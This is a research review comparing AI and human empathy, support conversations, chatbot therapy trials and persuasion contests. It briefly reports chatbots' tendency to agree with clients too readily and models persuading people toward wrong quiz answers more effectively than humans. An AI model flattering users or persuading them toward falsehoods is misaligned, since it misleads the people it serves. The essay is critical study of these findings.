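Most of the human writers in these studies have no special talent for comforting people. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tried to find better ones. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, and ten online workers replied to each. A panel picked the five most compassionate writers, and the researchers used only their replies. For two later experiments, the researchers recruited five volunteers from Toronto crisis lines. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them.

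Across four experiments, raters (556 in total) found GPT-4's replies more compassionate than those of either human group and preferred them overall. This is good evidence that AI's lead doesn't depend on comparing it with people who wrote carelessly. But five volunteers are a small sample of experts, and they normally help people over the phone, where they rely heavily on tone of voice and the chance to ask questions.

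The Center to Advance Palliative Care's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* (September 2026) describes a study in which people living with cancer preferred empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians. These physicians are a demanding baseline because difficult conversations are central to their work. The researchers suggest the AI's more positive language as a possible reason for the preference. A hopeful tone can comfort patients, but it can also mislead them about what to expect.

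### The writer and the label

Most of these comparisons didn't tell raters who wrote each reply. To measure how much knowing the source affects ratings, researchers can vary the actual writer and the stated writer separately. Some participants read AI text labeled as human, and others read human text labeled as AI. If AI and human texts with the same label get different ratings, the difference comes from the writing. If the same text is rated differently when its label changes, that comes from what raters believe about who wrote it.

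Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend facing a breakup. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4. In both cases they chose texts that earlier readers had found especially human-sounding, and GPT-4's instructions had been to sound human. Each participant rated five texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for three kinds of empathy:

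- **Cognitive:** the writer seems to detect what the other person feels.
- **Emotional:** the writer seems to experience similar emotions or situations.
- **Motivational:** the writer seems to want to engage with the person.

These are the average ratings from the first experiment, with 641 participants. Each row shows the actual writer, and each column shows what participants were told.

| Measure | Actual writer | Labeled human | No label | Labeled AI |
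|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Overall quality | GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | Person | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Cognitive empathy | GPT-4 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | Person | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Emotional empathy | GPT-4 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | Person | 3.96 | 3.95 | 3.86 |
| Motivational empathy | GPT-4 | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.13 |

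GPT-4's texts scored higher on quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy whether they were labeled as human or AI, with effect sizes (d) between 0.34 and 0.50. Human texts scored slightly higher on emotional empathy, but the difference could be due to chance. In everyday use the labels would be accurate, so the most practical comparison is between human text labeled as human and AI text labeled as AI. In that comparison, GPT-4's texts still scored higher on quality (3.91 to 3.64) but lower on emotional empathy (3.23 to 3.46).

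The label had no statistically significant effect in this experiment, but the AI label produced the lowest score in all eight rows, and the threshold for significance was strict (p < 0.01). The researchers also excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they could not correctly recall their instructions, which means many people had barely noticed the label.

The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of quality by 0.31 points and of emotional empathy by 0.33. The actual writer still affected quality more than the label did, with GPT-4's texts rated 0.59 points higher, and again made no significant difference to emotional empathy.

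The paper contains two slips. It reports GPT-4's lead on motivational empathy in the second experiment as a d of 0.68, the same as for cognitive empathy, but the averages and standard deviations imply about 0.38. A sentence in the discussion also states that people rated human-written text higher on emotional empathy, which neither experiment found.

Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against AI-labeled text is limited, but Rubin and colleagues found a stronger bias in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and got a reply labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated AI-written replies as less empathic when they believed an AI had written them. Even among people told that a human had replied, those who suspected AI help felt less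 supported.

According to a Harvard summary of the research, the label made almost no difference to replies that only showed understanding, but replies that expressed shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when people thought a human had sent them. This seems reasonable, because a program can correctly describe someone's situation, but readers have good reason to doubt a program's claim to feel that person's pain.

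The two papers may disagree partly because their raters had different roles. Rubin and colleagues' participants judged replies to their own experiences, while Festor and colleagues' read advice meant for someone else. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used observers, who rated GPT-4's replies higher even when told truthfully who wrote each one. Ovsyannikova and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which recipients of honestly labeled replies felt equally heard by humans and AI. Recipients have more reason to care whether anybody is listening. But the experiments differ in other ways, and nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same labeled replies to recipients and observers.

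AI text can lose its whole advantage over human text once people know its source, according to the title of a paper by Kleinert and colleagues (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human*. People may also rate AI replies higher and still choose a human when they can pick their partner (Penn State, *Q&A*, 2026).

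### How blind the raters really are

Raters may recognize AI replies by their style even when the replies are unlabeled. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, AI's lead in compassion was largest on the questions where its replies looked most obviously AI-written. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports five studies of everyday support in which many participants recognized the source, but the AI messages kept their benefit.

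Imperfect blinding is therefore unlikely to have created AI's lead. Most experiments with labels suggest that recognizing an AI lowers ratings or has no effect, so imperfect blinding would tend to make the lead look smaller. Raters who favor AI could inflate the lead, but Festor and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes toward AI gave higher ratings to the texts in general, and adjusting for those attitudes did not change the results.

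### Where AI text has no lead

Emotional empathy is the clearest case in these experiments, but the result needs careful interpretation because of how the question was worded. Festor and colleagues asked whether the writer seemed to experience similar emotions *or situations*. A person who writes "I went through this last year" will score well on that question, and AI replies rarely include such a sentence. Gueorguieva and colleagues found personal disclosures in 17% of replies by paid human writers, 68% of highly rated Reddit comments and none of the replies by the three models in their first study.

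A model trained to invent a breakup of its own might score higher on emotional empathy, but it would be lying. A tie on this measure is therefore partly a sign of honest behavior.

The Manchester studies, with 1,233 participants in total, compared messages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages by ordinary people. The AI messages seemed more supportive in situations that involved anger or fear, but the two worked equally well for sadness. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that someone who is angry about a lost promotion may have a next step to take, while a sad person often has a loss that no suggestion can fix. This would fit the researchers' finding that practical suggestions helped most.

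### Length, time and effort

AI's advantage might come from the length of its replies rather than skill with words. In Ayers and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's replies were significantly longer than the physicians', and readers may take length as a sign of care. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies as more empathic than those of surgeons and other clinicians, but its lead was no longer statistically significant when it had to be brief.

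But length can't fully explain the models' higher ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues had three models and freelancers with a background in psychology answer the same 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The freelancers and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words per reply, while Qwen2.5 averaged 166 and Llama 3.1 averaged 147. Raters still found all three models' replies more empathic than the freelancers', with effect sizes (d) between 0.37 and 0.45. Llama's advantage was about as large as GPT-4 Turbo's, even though its replies were much shorter.

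Time pressure is a plausible reason for much of the gap with doctors. A physician who answers messages between appointments has to be accurate and brief, and may have little time left for kindness. But the freelancers, who were paid to write supportive replies, and the crisis volunteers, who wrote theirs for a study, also scored below AI. The freelancers trailed AI by about half as much as health professionals did in the pooled results. That would fit with time pressure explaining part of the larger gap, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

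The writers may also not have tried hard enough, though the payment experiment that Shi and colleagues cite counts against this, since the gap remained. But payment can only increase effort, and someone who doesn't know what makes a reply comforting may work twice as long on it without making it more comforting.

### A well-liked formula

Gueorguieva and colleagues offer an explanation based on the text of the replies. They divided replies into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing the person's situation, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking questions. They then looked for sequences of tactics that many replies shared.

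AI replies mostly follow one template. They may open with sympathy, then paraphrase the problem and validate the feeling, then alternate advice or information with more reassurance. For example, a reply to someone who rages at video games would open with "I'm sorry to hear that," call the frustration understandable, list some ways to calm down, and close with a reminder that the person's health matters more than any game.

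The template matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies in the first study and 40% of the freelancers'. The researchers had built it from those same replies, which could exaggerate the fit, so they tested it on newer models and 1,000 more posts. In that test, it matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the highly rated Reddit comments.

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers a related explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He argues that language models combine the supportive writing of many people and lose the tactless parts, much as averaging many people's guesses of a cow's weight cancels their errors and beats most individual guesses. On this view, the comparison is between one person and something like a crowd, as in the norms study.

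The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because nobody can average two letters of condolence like two numbers. Developers also train models further on the kinds of answers people rate highly, which could produce the same smooth style.

Models often use this template, but that doesn't show which part of it readers like. In the Manchester study, adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful a message was. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a step-by-step way to rethink the problem, made people feel better whether a person or an AI had written them. If that holds more widely, the advice may matter more than the sympathetic opening.

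A rater who sees only one AI reply also can't notice that the next hundred have the same structure, but someone who reads such replies every evening might.

### Teaching people to write better replies

If people lack technique rather than motivation, teaching them should help even though paying them did not. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 968 Americans. Each had three four-minute text conversations in which they tried to support a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose relative had cancer. Between conversations, one group got personal feedback from an AI coach, a second watched two short videos by a human coach, a third got both, and a control group got neither.

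A language model scored the participants on six behaviors. They gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing feelings.

| Training | Gain in overall score, in standard deviations | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Comparison group | 2.9% |
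| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

"Reliably" means by more than measurement error would explain. The control group practiced with the model just as much and hardly changed, so the benefit came from the feedback and not from practice alone. The videos lasted about a minute and a half in total and produced more than half as much improvement as the AI coach. Although the average gain was large, nearly four in five people who had only the AI coach did not improve reliably.

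The design is circular because language models played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored the results, and the coaching covered the same behaviors as the scoring. As a check, 150 human raters chose the more empathic conversation from each pair they were shown. They picked the higher-scoring one 51% of the time when the scores differed by 1 point, 73% at 5 points and 93% at 10.

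Kumar and colleagues estimate that a blind observer would prefer a coached person's later conversation about two-thirds of the time, based on the AI coach's average gain of 2.9 points. That looks slightly high. The curve they fitted to the raters' choices gives about 58% for a 2.9-point gap, and a straight line between the observed results at 1 and 5 points gives about 61%. Either rate would be a worthwhile improvement from one short session, but nobody measured whether the improvement lasted or whether a real friend in trouble would notice it.

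The experiment also helps explain why more effort might not be enough. How empathic people considered themselves was almost unrelated to how they scored. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the automated judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The judge may have been harsh, but harshness alone would not explain why the two sets of scores were almost unrelated. People who believe they are already doing well have little reason to change what they write, even if they are paid to try harder.

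The penalty for advice seems to conflict with the Manchester results, where practical suggestions helped most. Timing may explain the difference. A person four minutes into describing a bereavement probably wants to be heard first, while someone who posts a problem online often wants suggestions. A coach that discourages all unrequested advice could help people listen better to someone who is grieving but make them less useful to someone posting online.

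Coaching did not make people write like chatbots. The researchers scored each message's novelty by how much it differed from the most similar message by another participant in the same scenario. Messages from AI supporters in simulated conversations averaged 0.18 to 0.20, compared with about 0.44 in randomly chosen human conversations. Participants' scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 after coaching. The opening of the AI template that Gueorguieva and colleagues described appeared in about 13% of the AI coach group's conversations both before and after training.

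## Live support conversations and therapy

Most of the blind comparisons relied on outside raters, but in Shi and colleagues' experiments, people had a live conversation and then rated the support they had received.

### Choosing a listener and getting one at random

The researchers first surveyed 250 people about which kind of listener they would choose, then ran two experiments with about 850 people each. Participants shared an emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, in a five-minute text chat. The researchers randomly assigned them a human or an AI partner, regardless of which kind they had chosen, and told them which they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

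Choice congruence means getting the partner you asked for. Suppose a man whose brother has stopped speaking to him asks for an AI. If the draw gives him an AI, his choice and his partner are congruent. If it gives him a stranger, they are incongruent. Two possible choices and two possible partners make four groups, and this is how they rated their partner's empathy in the two experiments combined:

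| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Had chosen an AI | 358 people, the highest ratings | 258 people, 0.72 points lower |
| Had chosen a human | 171 people, not significantly different from either group with a human partner | 157 people, 0.78 points lower |

Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one also enjoyed the conversation more than those who got a human (by 1.09 points), were more eager to continue it (by 1.15) and were more satisfied (by 1.22). The gap was smallest for empathy, so part of the AI's appeal may have been something other than warmth, such as quick and full replies, though the experiments didn't test this.

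Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had a significant lead on satisfaction, of 0.52 points, but not on empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. The claim in the paper's title that AI support is better "only when chosen" therefore holds for three of the four measures. These were also the smallest groups, and the experiments could have missed an AI lead of a few tenths of a point. Still, it is striking that people who had asked for a human and got a chatbot didn't rate it significantly lower than a human.

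The average result therefore depends on who takes part. Suppose the AI leads by 0.72 points among people who choose it and has no lead among everyone else. If 65% of the sample chooses AI, as in these experiments, the average lead is 0.47 points. If 25% does, the average lead is 0.18 points, although the lead within each group is the same.

### Getting your way, or getting an AI

Overall, people who got the kind of partner they had asked for, human or AI, gave higher ratings on all four measures. But among people who got a human, those who had asked for one were no happier than those who had asked for an AI. This suggests that the higher ratings don't simply reflect people liking to get what they asked for.

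A better explanation is that the people who choose AI are the ones it suits. The experiments can't confirm this, because the researchers could randomly assign partners but not preferences. Only the comparisons between partners within each row of the table are randomized.

The AI seems to have behaved the same way with people who had wanted an AI and people who had not. Shi and colleagues had an automated judge score the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores did not differ between the two groups. The difference was apparently in how people took the messages. But the judge scored only empathy, so it would have missed other differences, such as advice that suited one group better.

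The human listeners are a modest baseline because they were other participants in the study and had no training. The researchers excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages. These short conversations were more common with human partners, so excluding them probably helped the humans' scores. Including everyone who had a conversation did not change the results much.

Assignment wasn't perfectly random either. If the software couldn't find a human partner within three minutes, it switched the participant to an AI before revealing which kind of partner they had. A technical error in the first experiment also assigned some batches of participants to a single condition. Neither problem has an obvious link to how people felt about AI, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern.

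### What people expected from each listener

Most people chose the AI: 75.5% in the survey, 69.6% in the first experiment and 63.2% in the second. All of them also rated what they expected from a chatbot and from a human listener. The two groups had very different expectations. Each entry shows who they expected to do better, and by how many points:

| Expectation | People who chose AI (1,279) | People who chose a human (615) |
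|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human, by 0.10 | Human, by 2.24 |
| Not being judgmental | AI, by 1.93 | No significant difference |
| Good advice | AI, by 0.63 | Human, by 1.26 |
| Confidentiality | AI, by 1.04 | Human, by 0.97 |

So the people who chose AI expected about as much support from it as from a human, with much less risk of being judged.

Shi and colleagues then put the four expectations into one statistical model to see how well each predicted the choice when the others were held constant. Expected emotional support had the largest odds ratio, at 3.25, followed by nonjudgment (2.25), advice (1.40) and confidentiality (1.36). An odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of an outcome are when a predictor is one unit higher. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

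If someone has a one-in-three chance of choosing a human (odds of 0.5) and their expectation of human support, relative to AI, rises by one unit, the odds become 0.5 × 3.25 = 1.625, which is a chance of 1.625 / 2.625, or 62%. The same rise for nonjudgment takes the chance to 53%. These are associations, and someone who already likes talking to chatbots may rate them well on everything. To check another possible explanation, that people choose first and then adjust their beliefs to fit, the researchers changed the order of the questions between the survey and the experiments.

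After talking with a human stranger for five minutes, people rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, a large difference (d = 1.02). But people who had asked for a human and got one felt 0.69 points less supported than they had expected. Those who talked to an AI rated its support 1.07 points higher than they had expected, whichever partner they had chosen.

This suggests that some people avoid human listeners because of a fear of judgment that a short conversation would reduce. It doesn't show that people are wrong to fear the judgment of a parent or a manager, because a stranger who has been told to be supportive and will never meet you again is about the least threatening human listener possible.

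Their next choices fit the same pattern. When Shi and colleagues asked whom people would pick for a future emotional experience, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers present this as evidence that using AI leads people to choose it again. The group sizes above suggest that the human conversations account for most of this gap. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had chosen one beforehand, so their preference hardly changed. In the group assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The first question was about a conversation that day, though, and the second was about some future occasion. A separate 28-day study by the same team is a better guide to whether changes in preference last.

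### Preferring the human and rating the AI higher

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, also let people choose, but here most of the choices were for human empathy. In the first three of their four studies, participants read about a painful or happy event and imagined it happening to them. In one event, they arrive at their parents' house to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. They then picked a card from one of two decks, labeled "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. Each person did this 16 or 20 times.

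In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and said whether they wanted a human or an AI to reply to each one. The researchers obtained real replies to one or two of the situations, and participants came back to rate those replies. In the studies that used newly written replies, the AI was GPT-4o.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in rated empathy (7-point scale) |
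|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 (196 people) | The same kind of replies | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 (195 people) | Selected online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 (148 people) | Online workers, each answering one person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People choose human empathy but rate AI's higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox." According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

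The AI's lead varied greatly with who wrote the human replies. The undergraduates each wrote 40 replies to imaginary people, which is a dull task and a poor test of how people comfort a friend. The lead was much smaller against the selected replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' earlier experiments, and against ordinary online workers who each wrote to one real person. The situations also differed between studies, which may explain part of the variation.

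The paradox may arise because people want a human reply for reasons that have little to do with how well it reads. Two plausible reasons are that the reply feels authentic and that they feel connected to the writer. Wenger and colleagues found that AI had no robust lead over high-quality human replies on either measure.

The rating procedure may also have favored AI. Participants in these studies read an AI reply only when they had just asked for one, and AI did best under that condition in Shi and colleagues' experiments. A fair test of the paradox would sometimes give people a card from the deck they had not picked.

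Participants in all four studies thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, though they may have been rating how much effort the text would have taken a person. This complicates the argument, made by some philosophers and psychologists, that human empathy matters because it takes effort to give. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with one more point of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. Cameron told Penn State that human writers catch up with AI at the highest levels of effort.

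### Why the two groups chose differently

Shi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kind of contact. Wenger and colleagues offered a single written reply, while Shi and colleagues offered a live conversation, where participants may have been more afraid of being judged. In the deck experiments, the replies had already been written, so no human would learn anything about the participant.

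Wenger and colleagues' fourth study partly tests this, because a stranger did read about the participant's own life. People still chose a human 58.4% of the time. So if judgment is the explanation, people must worry about it in live conversation rather than when a stranger reads their story. Nobody has tested that by offering both formats to the same people.

How people interpret the word "human" may matter too. Shi and colleagues told people that the alternative to AI was another participant. Their later 28-day study didn't specify who the human was, and at the outset far more people wanted to discuss personal matters with a human than with an AI. The researchers suspect that people were thinking of friends, family or a therapist. They offer this to explain their later result, but a deck labeled only "HUMAN" also leaves people some room to imagine who that is.

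The number of choices could also explain why Wenger and colleagues' percentages are so close to 50. Someone who can choose freely 20 times has good reason to look in both decks. Shi and colleagues' participants chose once, and as far as they knew, that choice determined whom they would talk to. A mild preference can therefore produce a nearly even split in the first design and a large majority in the second. This doesn't explain why the two studies found opposite preferences, though.

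Neither team included a friend as an option. Cameron thinks people might accept less skillful empathy from someone who knows them well, and Wenger thinks AI may be most valuable when no human is available.

### Messages for anger and fear

In July 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots calm anger and fear better than people do. The reports were based on the five experiments by the University of Manchester and Durham University, published in the journal *Emotion*, whose findings on practical advice came up earlier. People and models wrote messages in response to set scenarios, such as being passed over for a promotion or coming home to a messy shared house, rather than holding live conversations. Participants rated the messages and reported how they felt.

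*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, with four of the experiments:

- In the first (279 people), the researchers sorted the comforting strategies in the messages by theme. The models mostly used the same ones as people.
- In the second (309 people), AI messages improved people's feelings more than human messages did, and seemed more supportive.
- The third (196 people) and fourth (188 people) looked for the reason, and led to the findings on validation and practical advice. In the third, messages that seemed more supportive went with greater improvement.

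The participants reported their own feelings, but the researchers supplied the situations. A few sentences about breathing exercises may work well on irritation at an imaginary housemate but badly on fury at a real one. The university's account doesn't include the size of the advantage for anger and fear, so the headlines give only its direction.

The AI's advantage might shrink in a conversation, because the person giving support can ask what the other has already tried. Sarah Walker, a co-author at Durham, says a friend who suggests a walk may also come along, which a chatbot can't do.

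### Chatbots on a scale made for therapists

Therapy has a plan and a goal, unlike five minutes of support from a stranger. Most research on chatbot therapists has used cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Trainers can already score how well a human delivers CBT. A rater reads, watches or listens to a session and scores general skills, such as warmth and understanding, and specific ones, such as identifying a client's key beliefs and choosing a suitable technique.

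*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues used this kind of scale on a chatbot. Sixty-five students with mild or moderate problems, such as perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations, each had one 30-minute session, exchanging an average of 49 messages with the chatbot. A second model monitored the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to working out the problem, then to an exercise and a polite ending.

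The scale runs to 66 points, and 40 is the usual minimum for competent therapy. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions, and its adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists averaged 40.3 on the same scale in a pooled analysis of 18 earlier studies.

The chatbot's score did not differ significantly from that of human therapists in the six best-conducted studies. This doesn't show that they are equal, because six studies leave a lot of uncertainty about the human average. The breakdown is more informative, because the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills and worse on specific techniques, particularly on adapting them to each person. This fits the evidence from written replies, in which models produced warm, well-liked messages that mostly followed one template.

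No human therapist took part in the study, so the human scores came from different clients, often with different problems, and from different raters, who may have been stricter or more lenient. The scale's designers also meant it for recordings, in which raters can hear tone of voice, but Herbener and colleagues' raters had only text. These raters, who were trained graduate students, knew they were scoring an AI, which may have lowered the chatbot's scores. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which ratings of therapy transcripts depended heavily on whether people thought a human or an AI was speaking.

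A human therapist outperformed a chatbot in a direct comparison described in Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025). Sebastian Acevedo of Emory University and colleagues had a psychiatrist with CBT experience and ChatGPT-3.5 each conduct 45-minute text sessions with a person playing a patient, using the same clinical scenarios. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees then read the transcripts without knowing that an AI was involved. Forty-three percent rated the psychiatrist very skillful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. They also thought the psychiatrist understood the patient's inner world better (36% to 19%), and they criticized ChatGPT for asking too few questions.

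The blinding makes this a cleaner comparison than Herbener and colleagues', although some raters remarked that one of the therapists sounded like an AI. The study included only one psychiatrist, and its 2022 model was already old when the results came out, so it is poor evidence about what current models can do. The complaint about questions is still worth taking seriously, because Herbener and colleagues' chatbot also struggled to guide people toward their own insights.

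Herbener warns that skill in a session is not the same as clinical effectiveness. A therapist can score well with a client who doesn't improve. He also points out that the scale wasn't designed to detect agreeing too readily, a typical fault of chatbots, and that challenging a client's beliefs is often an important part of treatment.

### Whether symptoms improve

Trials of symptom change measure depression or anxiety before and after people use a chatbot, and compare the change with that in a control group. The best-known trial of a generative AI chatbot tested Therabot, which Michael Heinz and colleagues trained on dialogue written with experts. The participants were adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The treatment group used Therabot daily for four weeks and then whenever they liked for another four. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial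 intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that their symptoms fell more than the control group's.

That control group was on a waiting list, so the trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. The comparisons with therapists described above did not measure symptoms.

Suppose everyone in a trial starts with a depression score of 15. After eight weeks, the chatbot users average 10 and the people on the waiting list average 13, because some people recover without treatment. The chatbot's effect is then 3 points. A third group that saw a therapist might have averaged 8 or 11, so a waiting-list trial can show that a chatbot is better than waiting, but not whether it is better or worse than a therapist. Waiting may also discourage people, which would make the chatbot look better. For people who can't get a therapist, though, waiting is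 the realistic alternative.

The earliest trial of a mental health chatbot had a slightly tougher control, a comparison group that received only information. The other group, also college students, used Woebot, which taught CBT techniques, for two weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that depression fell more in the Woebot group (d of about 0.44), but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

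He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, pooled 32 trials with 6,089 participants. Chatbots reduced depression in the short term by a Hedges' g of 0.29, so a random chatbot user would be doing better than a random member of a control group about 58% of the time. The effect on general anxiety was the same size. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of such reviews, lists the control groups: thirteen were passive (generally a waiting list or no treatment), eight received information, one received attention without treatment, and nine were "active". An active control in this field can be any other activity or treatment, not necessarily a therapist, so we can learn little from the pooled result about how chatbots compare with therapists.

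The review by He and colleagues found no significant long-term effects. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, note that most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the review could easily have missed a lasting benefit. The review is often cited in discussions of language models, but it stopped collecting trials in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, so it mostly describes an earlier generation of software.

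Newer reviews have found larger effects on depression without settling the matter:

| Review | Trials for depression | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (2023) | 32 in the whole review | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) | 27 | 0.55 | Low-certainty evidence |
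| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) | 10 | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |

The rise from 0.29 to 0.55 doesn't show that chatbots have improved. The review with the larger figure covered only CBT chatbots for adults who already had symptoms, and people with more symptoms have more room to improve. Its prediction interval runs from a very large benefit (1.23) to a slight harm (−0.13). The reviewers rated their certainty as low, because many trials had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely. They rated it very low for long-term anxiety.

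Quan and colleagues followed 19 people who used a support chatbot called PAIR for two weeks, averaging about four sessions a day each. People felt better after guided conversations and found them more helpful over time. The study had no control group and no human comparison, so it is unclear how much of this was due to PAIR. The more useful finding is that how understood people felt had little to do with how accurately PAIR estimated their emotions. PAIR made these estimates from what people wrote, and the researchers checked them against people's own ratings. People felt understood when PAIR asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings, and were annoyed when it forgot corrections they had made.

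## Persuasion contests between AI and people

Persuasion is easier to score than emotional support because researchers can measure how much a person's opinion changed. They can also pay human persuaders by results, which gives them a reason to try.

### Contests before 2026

In the best-known early contest, a spoken debate in February 2019, IBM's Project Debater faced the debating champion Harish Natarajan on whether to subsidize preschool. The system built its speeches from about 400 million newspaper articles and a library of hand-edited arguments. It lost the vote of an audience of about 800, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, though it had won one debate and almost tied another in 2018. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) described debating as an activity in which humans still prevailed.

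Language models soon caught up with ordinary people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online, some with GPT-4 and some with each other. GPT-4 had no significant lead over people unless it was given six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than when two people debated without such information. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater in about 64% of cases where the two differed. They also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error in that comparison, which raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, so the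 difference is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders based on their results. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right or wrong option, chosen at random for each question. Someone who ignored the persuader would pick the recommended option about half the time. Quiz takers picked it 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% to 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% to 85.1%). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a significant lead over the same human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

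### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in those two experiments were online workers, so the models may have beaten only amateurs. To address this, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. Software then matched each of them with a person or an AI, and they were not told which. The two exchanged messages, usually for about six turns (one turn is a message from the persuadee and the reply), and then the persuadee rated their agreement again. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, which was the most effective strategy in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational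 artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

The table gives each human group's effect compared with the control group, who chatted about something non-political. AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points (pp).

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | 7 days' notice of the stances | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
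| Selected laypeople (87) | £24 | 4 days' notice, and about 3 hours of conversations in a tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The selected laypeople came from a four-round, three-week tournament among 1,154 online workers, of whom the researchers invited roughly the best tenth. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten stances by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

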